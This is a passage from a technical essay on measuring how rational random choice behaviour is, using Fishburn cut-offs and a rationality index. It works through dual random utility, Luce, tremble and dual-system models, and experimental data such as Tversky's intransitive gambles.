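*Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) studies people who switch between two rankings. Its examples include a shopper who is sometimes in a hurry and a person whose long-run judgement sometimes gives way to temptation. Suppose such a person follows the first ranking with probability θ ≥ ½ and the second otherwise. If the rankings have different best options in a menu, the person chooses the first ranking's best with probability θ and the second's with probability 1 − θ. Every relative probability is therefore 0, (1 − θ)/θ or 1.

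For λ above (1 − θ)/θ, the cut-off keeps only the first ranking's best option, which is completely rational. For lower λ, it keeps the best option under each ranking. Choices from pairs then determine the only possible strict preference, in which x ≻ y exactly when both rankings place x above y. Each ranking's best option is always unbeaten, but this leaves open whether any other option can be unbeaten too.

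Suppose x is unbeaten in S but neither ranking places it first there. The first ranking places some y above x, so the second must place x above y, or y would beat x. Likewise, the second ranking places some z above x, so the first must place x above z. The first ranking therefore has the order y, x, z and the second has z, x, y. If no three options appear in opposite orders, C_λ is rational at every λ. If three do, the person sometimes chooses x from {x, y} and from {x, z} but never from {x, y, z}, so the Condorcet condition fails at every λ up to (1 − θ)/θ.

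This gives the result of Ok and Tserenjigmid: Λ(P) is empty if no triple is reversed, and (0, (1 − θ)/θ] otherwise.

| θ | Λ(P) with a reversed triple | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 1] | 0 |
| 0.6 | (0, 2/3] | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | (0, 1/3] | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | (0, 1/9] | 0.89 |

These intervals are nested, so the ordering can compare any two people of this kind. The ordering does not depend on how many triples are reversed. Someone with one reversed triple among ten options has the same failure set as someone whose second ranking is the exact reverse of the first.

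Reversals are hard to avoid when there are many options. Given one ranking of three options, five of the six possible second rankings contain no reversed triple. With four options, 14 of 24 contain none. With ten, it is 16,796 of more than 3.6 million, or fewer than one in 200. A person who switches between two unrelated rankings of many options will almost certainly fail on some triple.

Manzini and Mariotti's axioms for the model also imply this failure. When θ is not ½, a random choice function comes from two rankings if and only if it satisfies regularity and two further conditions. One of these, Negative Expansion, requires that if a person chooses x with different probabilities from S and T, both below 1, they never choose x from the combined menu. If both probabilities are positive, one ranking must place x first in S and the other must place it first in T, which is only possible with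 a reversed triple. In every such case, Negative Expansion requires a violation of the Condorcet condition.

### The politician and the population

Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a politician who wants to make all abortion illegal one day and defends a large budget for federally funded abortion clinics the next, depending on a coin toss. They contrast him with someone who always sides with the republicans on half the issues and with the socialists on the other half. This second person's opinions are unusual but neither random nor inconsistent. They conclude that their ordering accurately captures the common intuition about the politician.

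It does so only in part. If no centrist position exists and he tosses a coin between the two extremes, his index is 1. It is also 1 if his socialist side dislikes centrists even more than republicans, because his rankings are then republican > centrist > socialist and socialist > republican > centrist, which contain no reversed triple. He changes sides just as often in both cases. His score of 0 comes entirely from how he treats the centrist position. That treatment is inconsistent, since no ranking explains it, even an incomplete one. But most people would object to him for changing sides every few days, and the Fishburn cut-offs cannot penalise this without also penalising the traveller. The traveller finds the two cities hard to compare, while the politician is presumably sure of his position each day, but choice probabilities contain no information about this difference.

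A defender of random utility can reply that each of the politician's rankings is rational, and that the model was meant for populations such as the evenly split parliament. Ok and Tserenjigmid accept this. But they say that if P describes a population, asking whether P is rational means asking whether society is rational, which they find of little interest. They cite the economist James Buchanan, who argued in 1954 that society is not an organic entity and so cannot be rational or irrational.

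The reply is right about populations, and this matters in practice because population data can look like one person's. Manzini and Mariotti mention household purchases, where records usually don't show which partner decided. If a couple have opposite tastes and shop equally often, their joint record has an index of 0 although neither chose inconsistently. An observer therefore needs to know that one person produced the data before using the index.

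The reply does not show that the politician himself is rational, because a rational ranking at each moment does not make his choices consistent over time. Nor does the population reading guarantee that the members are rational, as Caliari and Petri's example of the diners showed. When two groups rank three options in opposite orders and the larger group has a share θ above two thirds, Caliari and Petri's bound implies only that a share of at least 3θ − 2 of the people follow a ranking, which is a quarter of them when θ is 0.75.

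### Three or more rankings

With more rankings, suppose the most common one has probability θ₁ above ½. Its best option in any menu has probability at least θ₁, and every other option has at most 1 − θ₁. For λ above (1 − θ₁)/θ₁, the cut-off therefore keeps only that ranking's best option. All failures lie in (0, (1 − θ₁)/θ₁], and the index is at least 2 − 1/θ₁. Someone who follows one ranking nine times in ten scores at least 8/9, whatever the other rankings are. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that the failure set fills the whole interval if all the other rankings reverse the main ranking's order of the same three options.

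If no ranking has a probability above ½, the index can fall to 0. Suppose a customer ranks the lunch menu in one of three ways. Curry is first with probability 0.4, pasta with 0.35 and salad with 0.25, and soup is always second. She chooses soup over curry with probability 0.6, over pasta with 0.65 and over salad with 0.75. Soup is the more likely choice in every pair that includes it, so its relative probability in those pairs is 1. But she never chooses it from the full menu, so the Condorcet condition fails at every λ. These probabilities still pass the Block–Marschak test, because they come from a fixed distribution over rankings.

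Ok and Tserenjigmid also give a sufficient condition for maximal rationality. The main ranking must have a probability above ½, and whenever it places a third option between x and z, all the other rankings must put x and z in the same order as it does. The other rankings can therefore differ from it only by swapping neighbours, so no option moves more than one place. If the main ranking is soup, curry, pasta, salad, another ranking may start with curry, soup or end with salad, pasta, or both. The person then chooses only the main ranking's best available option or the option just below it in that ranking, and the odds between these two are the same in every menu. The condition is strict, allowing only 89 rankings of ten options, including the main one.

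Moving an option by two places can be enough to cause a failure. In one example, a person draws the ranking xyz with probability 2/3 and yxz and zxy with probability 1/6 each.

| Menu | x | y | z | Lowest relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 5/6 | 1/6 | – | 1/5 |
| x, z | 5/6 | – | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| y, z | – | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| All three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

In each pair that contains x, only one of the two less common rankings leads to a choice other than x, but in the full menu both do. The probability of x therefore falls from 5/6 to 2/3, while y and z each keep the probability of 1/6 that they have against x. Their probabilities relative to that of x rise from 1/5 to 1/4, so the Chernoff condition fails for λ in Λ(P) = (1/5, 1/4]. At λ = 0.22, the choices from pairs imply a strict preference for x over y and y over z, but all three options meet the cut-off in the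 full menu. The index is 0.95, so the failure is mild. It has the same cause as the failure with two urns of tea.

The sufficient condition is not necessary. In Luce's model with weights of 100, 10 and 1, the ranking that follows the weights has probability 100/111 × 10/11, or about 0.82. The other five rankings, including the exact reverse, also have positive probability, yet the model is maximally rational. A full characterisation must therefore consider the probabilities of the rankings as well as their content. Ok and Tserenjigmid left this characterisation open in 2023 for three or more rankings, and it appears to remain open. One can still calculate Λ(P) directly for a particular distribution.

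### Luce's model with a shortlist

Luce's model is maximally rational because the odds between two options are the same in every menu. To allow for options that a person never chooses, Echenique and Saito have the person narrow each menu to a shortlist and then choose from it by Luce's formula. In their general version, the shortlist can be any non-empty part of the menu, so the consistency of the choices depends on the shortlists. Suppose a customer shortlists only tea when it is offered with just juice or just coffee, but shortlists only juice and coffee when all three are offered. She always chooses tea from either pair and never from the full menu, so Λ(P) = (0, 1] whatever the Luce weights are.

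A person who shortlists fewer options is not necessarily less rational. If the shortlist always consists of the best options under some complete preorder, P satisfies Luce's Choice Axiom, which combines WARP with conditional probability. P is then maximally rational, regardless of how many options are on the shortlist or how they are weighted.

The two-stage Luce model lies between these cases. Some options may *dominate* others, and the shortlist contains every available option that no other available option dominates. The dominance relation is transitive but may be incomplete. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that the model is maximally rational if a dominating option always has a larger weight than the option it dominates.

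For a given λ, say that x ≻ y if x dominates y or λu(x) > u(y). This relation is transitive. For instance, if λu(x) > u(y) and y dominates z, then u(y) > u(z), so λu(x) > u(z). The other cases are similar. The option with the highest weight in a menu is always on the shortlist, because anything that dominated it would have a higher weight. It is therefore also the favourite, and C_λ keeps exactly the options that nothing dominates and whose weight is at least λ times the highest in the menu. These are the unbeaten options under ≻, so C_λ is rational. The argument still works if a dominating option has the same weight as the one it dominates. The traveller fits the model in this way, with equal weights for all three trips.

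If the weights don't follow the dominance order, the proof fails and the person's choices may fail the tests too. When the traveller's weights are 9 for full-price Paris and 1 for each of the other trips, Rome's relative probability is 1/9 against full-price Paris but 1 when all three trips are available. The Chernoff condition and transitivity both fail on the interval (1/9, 1], and the index is only 0.11.

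Weight and dominance do not have to be closely connected, however. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, studies a stricter model in which an option that outweighs x must dominate everything that x dominates. Suppose a customer gives curry a weight of 3, fresh soup 2 and reheated soup 1. Fresh soup dominates reheated soup because the two are easy to compare, but curry dominates neither. She always chooses fresh soup over reheated and usually chooses curry over fresh soup, yet she chooses reheated soup over curry one time in four. Horan's model excludes her, but her failure set is still empty, because maximal rationality only requires that no option dominates one with a higher weight.

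### A violation of regularity with an index of 1

A two-stage Luce chooser can be maximally rational and still violate regularity. Echenique and Saito point out that their model allows such violations. Suppose a canteen serves soup (weight 10) and two dishes of yesterday's pasta (weight 6 each), then adds fresh pasta (weight 7). A customer never takes yesterday's pasta when fresh pasta is available, but she finds soup hard to compare with any of the pasta dishes.

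| On offer | Soup | Yesterday's pasta, each dish | Fresh pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fresh pasta | 10/22 ≈ 0.45 | 6/22 ≈ 0.27 | – |
| With fresh pasta | 10/17 ≈ 0.59 | 0 | 7/17 ≈ 0.41 |

Adding fresh pasta to the menu makes her more likely to choose soup. This violates regularity, so no distribution over rankings can explain her choices. But dominance agrees with weight, so every Fishburn cut-off gives a consistent ranking.

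| Cut-off λ | Kept without fresh pasta | Kept with fresh pasta | Strict preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.6 | all three | soup, fresh pasta | fresh over yesterday's pasta |
| above 0.6, up to 0.7 | soup | soup, fresh pasta | soup and fresh pasta over yesterday's |
| above 0.7 | soup | soup | soup, then fresh pasta, then yesterday's |

The violation can be as large as one likes. With ten dishes of yesterday's pasta, the probability of soup rises from 10/70, or 0.14, to 0.59, and the index stays at 1. Soup is the favourite before and after, so its relative probability does not change, and the probability of each of yesterday's dishes falls to 0.

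This customer violates regularity but has an index of 1, while the politician and the customer who always ranks soup second satisfy regularity but have an index of 0. Regularity and maximal rationality are therefore logically independent. A person can also satisfy both, as in Luce's original model, or neither, like the original canteen customer. Random utility and maximal rationality are also independent, even for choices from pairs, where He and Natenzon show that moderate utility and random utility overlap but neither contains the other.

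The example is weaker evidence against regularity if people wouldn't choose like this. The customer's probability of choosing soup is low at first because Luce's formula treats two similar plates of pasta as separate options. If she first decided between soup and pasta, and only then which pasta to have, a better pasta would make soup less likely or leave its probability unchanged. So the violation depends on the same treatment of similar options that makes Luce's model unrealistic for duplicates, although her preferences are consistent in either case.

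### The tremble model

In the tremble model, a person has a strict ranking and chooses the best available option with probability α. Otherwise their hand trembles and they take any option from the menu at random, possibly the best one. In a menu of m options, the best has probability α + (1 − α)/m and each of the others has (1 − α)/m. The relative probability of every option except the best is therefore

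r_m = (1 − α)/(1 + (m − 1)α).

This falls as the menu grows, so the Chernoff condition always holds. In pairs, the less likely option always has relative probability r_2, so transitivity holds as well. The Condorcet condition is the one that fails. An option that is not the best in a menu of m has a relative probability of at least r_2 in every pair but only r_m in the menu, so the condition fails on (r_m, r_2]. This interval is longest for the largest menu. With k options in total,

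Λ(P) = ( (1 − α)/(1 + (k − 1)α), (1 − α)/(1 + α) ].

The length of this interval is (k − 2)α(1 − α) / [(1 + α)(1 + (k − 1)α)], which is 0 at α = 0 and at α = 1. To find its maximum, set the derivative to zero. This reduces to

(2k − 1)α² + 2α − 1 = 0,

and the positive solution is α = 1/(1 + √(2k)). The index is lowest there, and substituting this α gives a minimum of 4/(2 + √(2k)). With eight options, the minimum is at α = 0.2.

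| α, with eight options | Λ(P) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 1 |
| 0.8 | (0.03, 0.11] | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | (0.11, 0.33] | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | (0.33, 0.67] | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | (0.70, 0.90] | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | (0.93, 0.98] | 0.95 |
| 0 | empty | 1 |

The failure sets at α = 0 and α = 1 are empty. Between these values, both ends of the interval move down as α rises, so no failure set contains another. The ordering therefore doesn't rank two people who tremble at different rates, and only the index does. The index ranks a person who follows their preferences in 1% of choices above one who follows them in 80%.

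Ok and Tserenjigmid defend this. When trembles are rare, it makes sense to call them mistakes, and the index rises as they become rarer. When nearly every choice is a tremble, random choice is the person's normal behaviour and the ranking has little influence. At α = 0 the person chooses exactly like someone who is indifferent among all the options. The problem is also limited to extreme cases. With three options the index reaches its minimum at α ≈ 0.29, and with more options the minimum is at a lower α. For anyone who follows their ranking at least half the time, fewer trembles always mean a higher index.

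The dip in the middle is harder to defend. The person has one consistent ranking throughout and scores below 1 only because trembles, like the soup lover's lapses, require a lower cut-off in larger menus. If an observer used the cut-off λ_m = (1 − t)/(1 + (m − 1)t) for some t between 0 and 1, they would keep every option when α ≤ t and only the best when α > t, whatever the size of the menu, so the person would be rational at every t. The Fishburn family excludes this rule because its cut-off varies with menu size.

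The lowest possible score also falls as the number of options grows, from about 0.90 with three options to 0.62 with ten and 0.33 with fifty. A researcher who compared people's scores across experiments with different numbers of options would therefore partly be measuring the design of the experiments. With data from pairs alone, trembles do not lower the index.

### Rationality as consistency or as deliberation

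An alternative is to measure how often the person optimises. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that a person deliberates with probability α and then chooses the best option, and otherwise chooses intuitively by Luce's formula. The tremble model is the special case in which all the intuitive weights are equal. Masatlioglu and Vu propose α as a measure of rationality and criticise the swap index because it can get worse as the person deliberates more.

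The Fishburn index has the same property, even when choice is far from uniform. Suppose a person, on reflection, ranks salad first, soup second and cake last, but their intuitive weights are 1 for salad, 2 for soup and 4 for cake, which reverses that ranking.

| Probability of deliberating | Λ(P) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | 1 |
| 0.1 | (0.39, 0.44] ∪ (0.50, 0.67] | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.67] | 0.58 |
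| 0.9 | (0.03, 0.09] | 0.94 |

Someone who deliberates half the time scores lower than someone who deliberates one time in ten. This makes sense for a measure of consistency, though it would be absurd for a measure of good judgement. A person who nearly always follows intuition behaves almost as if they had one set of tastes, while a person who divides their choices between two opposed sets does not. For the same reason, the politician's score falls as his coin gets closer to fair.

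Estimating α requires confidence in the model. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from pairs and triples uniquely determine α, the ranking and the intuitive weights if α is the same in every menu. But people may well deliberate less when a menu is long or its options are similar. If α can vary, different rankings may fit the same data. In one of their examples, a person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x with probability 3/4 each, and chooses all three equally often from the full menu. Three different rankings fit these probabilities, and they disagree about every pair. The Fishburn index is 1/3 whichever ranking is correct, since Λ(P) = (1/3, 1] depends only on the choice probabilities.

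Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that their method can be too coarse when the observer already knows why a person's choices vary, and that a more refined measure may then be better. If there is good evidence that the variation comes from lapses of attention, α is the more useful measure. Without such evidence, an observer cannot distinguish a person who has firm preferences but rarely consults them from one who has almost no preferences. In the tremble model with α = 0.01, both would choose the better option of a pair 50.5 per cent of the time. An index near 1 is then a reasonable measure of how consistent the choices are, but it is not evidence that the person chooses well.

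## Evidence from repeated choices between pairs

The models so far give exact choice probabilities. An experimenter has to estimate them by offering the same person the same menu many times, which is impractical for every menu unless there are few options. Ten options form 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more options. Offering each pair 20 times takes 900 choices, while offering each menu 20 times takes 20,260. Most experiments of this kind therefore use only pairs.

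Such experiments test only transitivity, because regularity and the Chernoff and Condorcet conditions compare menus of different sizes. The politician who tosses a coin between two opposed programmes has an index of 0 when the observer sees all his choices. His index is 1 when the observer sees only his choices from pairs, because he takes each position half the time. A perfect score on pairs therefore does not show how a person would choose from three options.

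### Tversky's gambles

The best-known data come from Tversky (1969), who in *Intransitivity of Preferences* offered people pairs drawn from five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, so a person might overlook that difference and choose the gamble with the higher prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chances between a and e is too large to overlook, so the same person might choose e over a, completing a cycle.

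Eight people chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five sessions, with decoy choices in between. Tversky concluded that five of them violated weak stochastic transitivity, and held that inconsistency alone could not explain such violations. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober repeated the experiment with 18 more people, using computers, updated prizes and a single session. Pooling the two experiments gives 26 people and 5,200 choices.

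### Deciding whether a rare choice counts

Suppose someone chooses b over a in five of 20 choices. She may find b acceptable, or she may have chosen it by mistake. A Fishburn cut-off keeps b if its true probability of being chosen is at least λ/(1 + λ), but the observer knows only the count. Balakrishnan and colleagues test the null hypothesis that b's probability reaches this threshold, and drop b only if the count would be surprisingly low under that hypothesis.

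If the trials are independent and the probability never changes, the count follows a binomial distribution. The observer finds the largest number w for which

Prob(count ≤ w) ≤ 0.05 when the true probability is exactly λ/(1 + λ),

and drops any option that the person took w times or fewer. At λ = 1 the threshold is ½. A fair coin gives five heads or fewer in 20 tosses with probability 0.02, and six or fewer with probability 0.06, so w is 5. The observer drops b at five choices and would keep it at six.

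With 20 trials, w is 0 at λ = 0.1, 1 at 0.3, 2 at 0.5, 4 at 0.7, and 5 at both 0.9 and 1. An option chosen three times in 20 is therefore kept at λ = 0.5 but not at 0.7. With only six trials, the rule keeps any option the person chose even once, whatever the value of λ. With 50 trials and λ = 1, an option must be chosen at least 19 times to be kept. As the number of trials grows, w as a share of the trials approaches λ/(1 + λ).

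The test limits the risk of wrongly dropping an option but not the risk of wrongly keeping one. Suppose a person takes b by mistake one time in ten. At λ = 0.5 the observer should drop b, but with probability 0.32 the person will take b at least three times in 20 trials, and the test will keep it. For pairs, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that the inferred set contains the true one with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee fails at low cut-offs because their rule always drops an option that the person never took. At λ = 0.1 the threshold is 1/11, and a person who takes b with exactly that probability has a 0.15 probability of never taking it in 20 trials.

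Independence is a strong assumption too. Someone who preferred a in the first two of Tversky's five sessions and b in the last three would choose a 8 times and b 12 times. Because the test uses only these totals, it would treat her like someone who had mixed the two throughout, even though the order of her choices is evidence that she changed her mind.

### How many of the 26 satisfy WARP

Balakrishnan and colleagues inferred a choice correspondence for each person and checked whether it satisfied WARP. Because no pair contains another, this meant checking whether a complete preorder fits the person's choices. They compared the results with weak stochastic transitivity, which 14 of the 26 people violate if the observer treats the recorded frequencies as the true choice probabilities.

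| λ | Choices needed out of 20 | Satisfy WARP | Violate both | Violate only weak transitivity | Violate only WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 (57.7%) | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 14 (53.8%) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 (46.2%) | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 (38.5%) | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 (30.8%) | 14 | 0 | 4 |

The method does not guarantee the decline in these data. One person satisfies WARP at λ = 0.3 and violates it at 0.5, and another does the opposite. At λ = 0, ten people who violate weak transitivity satisfy WARP. The test is lenient at this value because anyone who chose each gamble in every pair at least once counts as indifferent among all five.

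The last row needs careful reading because the test allows for sampling error. Without that allowance, an option would survive at λ = 1 exactly when the person took it at least half the time, and WARP would coincide with weak transitivity. The four people who violate only WARP must therefore do so because of the allowance. This can happen under Luce's model. If soup, curry and pasta have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a typical record of 20 trials per pair has curry chosen 7 times against soup, pasta 7 times against curry and pasta 4 times against soup. The test at λ = 1 keeps both options in the first two pairs but only soup in the third. No complete preorder fits this pattern, although the true probabilities give a strict ranking at that cut-off. An incomplete preorder does fit, with soup above pasta and curry unranked. The fall to 30.8 per cent is thus partly due to the requirement of completeness,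 which the New York traveller also fails.

Balakrishnan and colleagues direct their analysis at papers on deterministic choice, which often cite Tversky's experiment as proof that people choose in cycles. Tversky reported choice frequencies, and only a cut-off of 1 with no allowance for sampling error turns every cycle of majorities into a cycle of choices. Lower cut-offs do so only if the majorities are large enough. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider a cut-off of 1 extreme. A person who is indifferent between two gambles still has to choose, and may well take one of them only 30 per cent of the time.

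### Failure sets for the same people

Ok and Tserenjigmid apply every cut-off to the same data and accept incomplete preorders. They treat the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities because they intend the exercise as an illustration. Nine of the 26 people are maximally rational. Eight of these satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, and the ninth fails it only because of an exact tie.

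Two more people have an index of 0.93, and five score far lower. The lowest scorer, Subject 21 from Tversky's original group, has the failure set (0.05, 1], so their choices contain a cycle at almost any cut-off. Subject 1's failure set has two parts, from 0.43 to 0.54 and from 0.67 to 1, which give an index of about 0.56. The ordering is incomplete but still useful, because it ranks every person above or below at least one other.

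Treating observed choice frequencies as exact makes people look less rational than they are. Someone who tosses a fair coin between two gambles will split 20 choices 12 to 8, or more unevenly, about half the time. Any cut-off above 2/3 then turns the split into a strict preference. If she is indifferent among all five gambles and none of her ten pairs splits evenly, only 120 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of majorities contain no cycle. Her true index is 1, but her recorded index will usually be lower. Ok and Tserenjigmid say they would have counted the two people at 0.93 as maximally rational if they had allowed for sampling error, so nine is a cautious figure.

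For random utility the relevant condition on pairs is the *triangle condition*,

p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) ≤ 2 for all x, y and z.

The inequality p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) ≤ 2 is necessary for the choice probabilities to come from a probability distribution over rankings, because any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x". Fishburn proved in 1992 that it is also sufficient when there are at most five options. Maximal rationality implies the inequality. If at most one of the three probabilities exceeds ½, their sum is at most 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. If two do, say p(x,y) and p(y,z), let m be the smaller and M the larger. Maximal rationality gives p(x,z) ≥ m, so p(z,x) ≤ 1 − m, and the sum is at most m + M + (1 − m) = 1 + M ≤ 2.

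Sixteen of the 26 people satisfy the triangle condition. They include all 12 who satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and four who violate it. Random utility does not distinguish these four from the other 12, but the index does. For example, three of the four score lower than all three weakly transitive people who are not maximally rational. One of the four is Subject 25, whose violation of weak transitivity Tversky judged statistically significant.

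### The dispute over intransitivity

Subject 25 illustrates an objection to Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that violating weak stochastic transitivity does not imply intransitive preferences, because a person whose preferences change between occasions can violate it even if her ranking is transitive each time. This can happen even with the cycle of five gambles. Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a 15 times in 20 each, and splits evenly in the other five pairs. No sum in the triangle condition exceeds 2, so a mixture of rankings explains her choices exactly, but her failure set is still (1/3, 1].

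Iverson and Falmagne also raised a purely statistical objection in 1985, arguing that Tversky had used an inappropriate test. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that his data show no significant violations of weak transitivity under better tests, and that later authors rarely mention this. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered more than 20 other studies of people and animals and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), recent attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment have not reproduced the pattern he reported.

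Ranyard and Taylor read the replications differently. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviews six of them by fitting a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. The model fits most individuals well, and many of them violate weak transitivity in the way it predicts.

Stronger evidence may come from lotteries designed to produce cycles. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. Each has an average prize of 5. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore make cyclical choices. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built pairs of lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle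 can be the most common pattern, even after considering transitive explanations based on random variation.

Tversky's data do not establish intransitivity, since too many people in them could have had transitive but changing preferences. But passing the triangle condition does not establish transitivity either. Someone might choose x over y, y over z and z over x on half her days, and make the opposite three choices on the other days. Every pair then splits evenly, so she satisfies the triangle condition and strong stochastic transitivity, and her index is 1, yet no ranking describes her choices on any day. An observer could detect this from a record of which choices she made on the same day, but not from the totals for each pair.

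### Mixtures of people

Many experiments collect only a few choices from each person and pool them. The pooled frequencies may then violate a transitivity condition merely because people differ. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si 2026) gives an example from an experiment on snacks. Subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61 per cent. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 84 per cent. The violation could arise because chocolate is hard to compare with fruit, but the same figures could also come from the following population, in which nobody finds any comparison hard.

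| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

Si tests whether pooled frequencies could be an average over people who each satisfy a given condition. The possible averages form a convex set, and the test measures how far the data lie outside it, allowing for sampling error. The test allows each person to choose randomly and tastes to follow any distribution.

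Differences between people cannot explain every violation of strong transitivity. Suppose pooled choices favour A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, but A over C only 60 per cent. If every person satisfied strong transitivity, each would also satisfy the triangle condition, and so would the average. But the shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the condition's limit of 2, so at least some people must violate strong transitivity. A single person who found A and C hard to compare could produce these figures and still satisfy weak transitivity. Differences between people can explain some violations of weak transitivity, such as the cycle produced by three equal groups with the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy.

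In the snack data and in an experiment where people judged which images looked alike, Si finds that differences between people explain the failures of strong transitivity better than difficulty of comparison does. That explanation fits more of the real data and less of the randomly generated data. The pooled answers of the Michigan inmates who judged the areas of rectangles satisfy the triangle condition, so inmates with fixed but different opinions could also have produced them.

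### A larger experiment and an algorithm

Paul Feldman and John Rehbeck published a much larger data set in 2022, with 144 subjects, 27 risky options and 79 pairs. For each pair, subjects set the probability of receiving each option, in steps of one percentage point, rather than choosing from the pair repeatedly. Fifty-six of the 144 subjects gave both options a positive probability in more than half of the pairs.

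The 27 options form 351 pairs, most of which are missing from the experiment, so a condition on triples could overlook a cycle. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore replace it with *acyclicity*. Suppose the cut-off keeps only the first option in each of the pairs {x₁,x₂}, {x₂,x₃}, …, {xₙ₋₁,xₙ}. Acyclicity requires that, if the experiment also includes {x₁,xₙ}, the cut-off keeps only x₁ from that pair. For each λ, acyclicity holds exactly when some preorder fits the recorded choices.

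Checking every possible chain of options one by one could take very long. Ok and Tserenjigmid instead use a graph in which each option is a point. In outline, for every relative probability θ below 1 that occurs in the person's data, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw an arrow from x to y if y's relative probability against x is at most θ. Any cut-off above θ then ranks x strictly above y.
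2. Find all the options that one can reach from each starting point by following arrows.
3. Look for recorded pairs {x,z} in which z is reachable from x but has a relative probability r above θ. The person fails at every cut-off in (θ, r], because the arrows rank x above z while the cut-off keeps z.

The union of these intervals over all θ is the failure set. One of Feldman and Rehbeck's subjects gave all the probability to option 2 against 11, to 11 against 1, to 1 against 12, and to 12 against 2. At θ = 0, arrows run from 2 to 11, from 11 to 1 and from 1 to 12, so 12 is reachable from 2. But 12 has a relative probability of 1 against 2, so the subject fails on the whole of (0, 1]. No three of these options form a cycle in the recorded pairs, so a test of triples would not have detected this failure.

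The running time grows with the number of values of θ multiplied by the square of the number of pairs, or about 312,000 basic steps per person here. A personal computer processed all 144 subjects in under ten minutes. One subject was maximally rational, 122 were minimally rational, and 21 were in between. Twenty of those 21 had failure sets that ran from some cut-off up to 1, so the ordering can compare any two of them.

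Ok and Tserenjigmid offer several explanations for such low scores. More pairs mean more opportunities for a cycle, and most earlier experiments used 25 or fewer. Most of the 122 subjects also tended to give one option all the probability, whereas 19 of the 21 intermediate subjects gave both options some probability in more than two thirds of their pairs. A single cycle of choices made with probability 1 reduces the index to 0, even if the rest of the record is consistent. Subjects may also have lacked a complete ranking and chosen only because the experiment forced them to. Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) found more inconsistency when subjects had to choose than when they did not.

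The dependence on choices made with certainty seems to me the most important of these. If someone follows a ranking with certainty in all the other pairs, one wrong choice that completes a cycle can lower their score from 1 to 0. With one observation per pair, no statistical test can correct for that mistake. The hybrid method based on Houtman and Maks would suit such data better.

It is also unclear how to interpret these probabilities, since a subject who mixes two lotteries may prefer the mixture to either one alone. Ok and Tserenjigmid note that models of deliberate randomisation need not be maximally rational, and that some violate weak stochastic transitivity.

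### Letting people select several options

An experimenter can ask subjects for their set of acceptable options instead of inferring it from repeated choices. Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, did this with 214 subjects and four paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, remembering letters and copying them. The subjects chose from all 11 menus of two or more tasks. Some had to select a single task from each menu, but most could select several.

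The design asks people to choose both with and without a small bonus for each task selected, because the bonus can tempt them to add unwanted tasks. Without the bonus, a person may leave out tasks she finds just as good as those she selects, because including them gains her nothing. With it, she includes all the best tasks and perhaps some slightly worse ones. The true set of best tasks should therefore lie between the two selections, and it is known exactly if they match. Among 180 subjects who chose both ways, the selections matched in every menu for 18 per cent. For another 40 per cent, the selection without a bonus was always contained in the selection with one.

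| Procedure | Share satisfying WARP |
|---|---|
| One task only | 57% |
| Several allowed, no bonus | 44% |
| Several allowed, bonus of up to one cent | 40% |
| Both answers agree in every menu | 97% |

Bouacida had suspected that forcing people to select one option was a cause of WARP violations, but people satisfy WARP less often when they may select several. A smaller share of the possible choices satisfies WARP when sets are allowed, so the lower rate does not mean that people chose less consistently. Of the 20,736 ways to select one task from each of the 11 menus, 24 satisfy WARP, or one in 864. With sets allowed, 75 of about 26 million do, or one in 350,000. The 97 per cent figure covers only people who gave the same answers twice, so it is not representative.

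Incomplete preferences explained hardly any more of the selections than complete ones did. This counts against incompleteness as a general explanation for inconsistency, at least for familiar kinds of task. Ties, however, were common. More than half of all selections contained several tasks, and only 15 per cent of subjects always selected a single task when there was no bonus.

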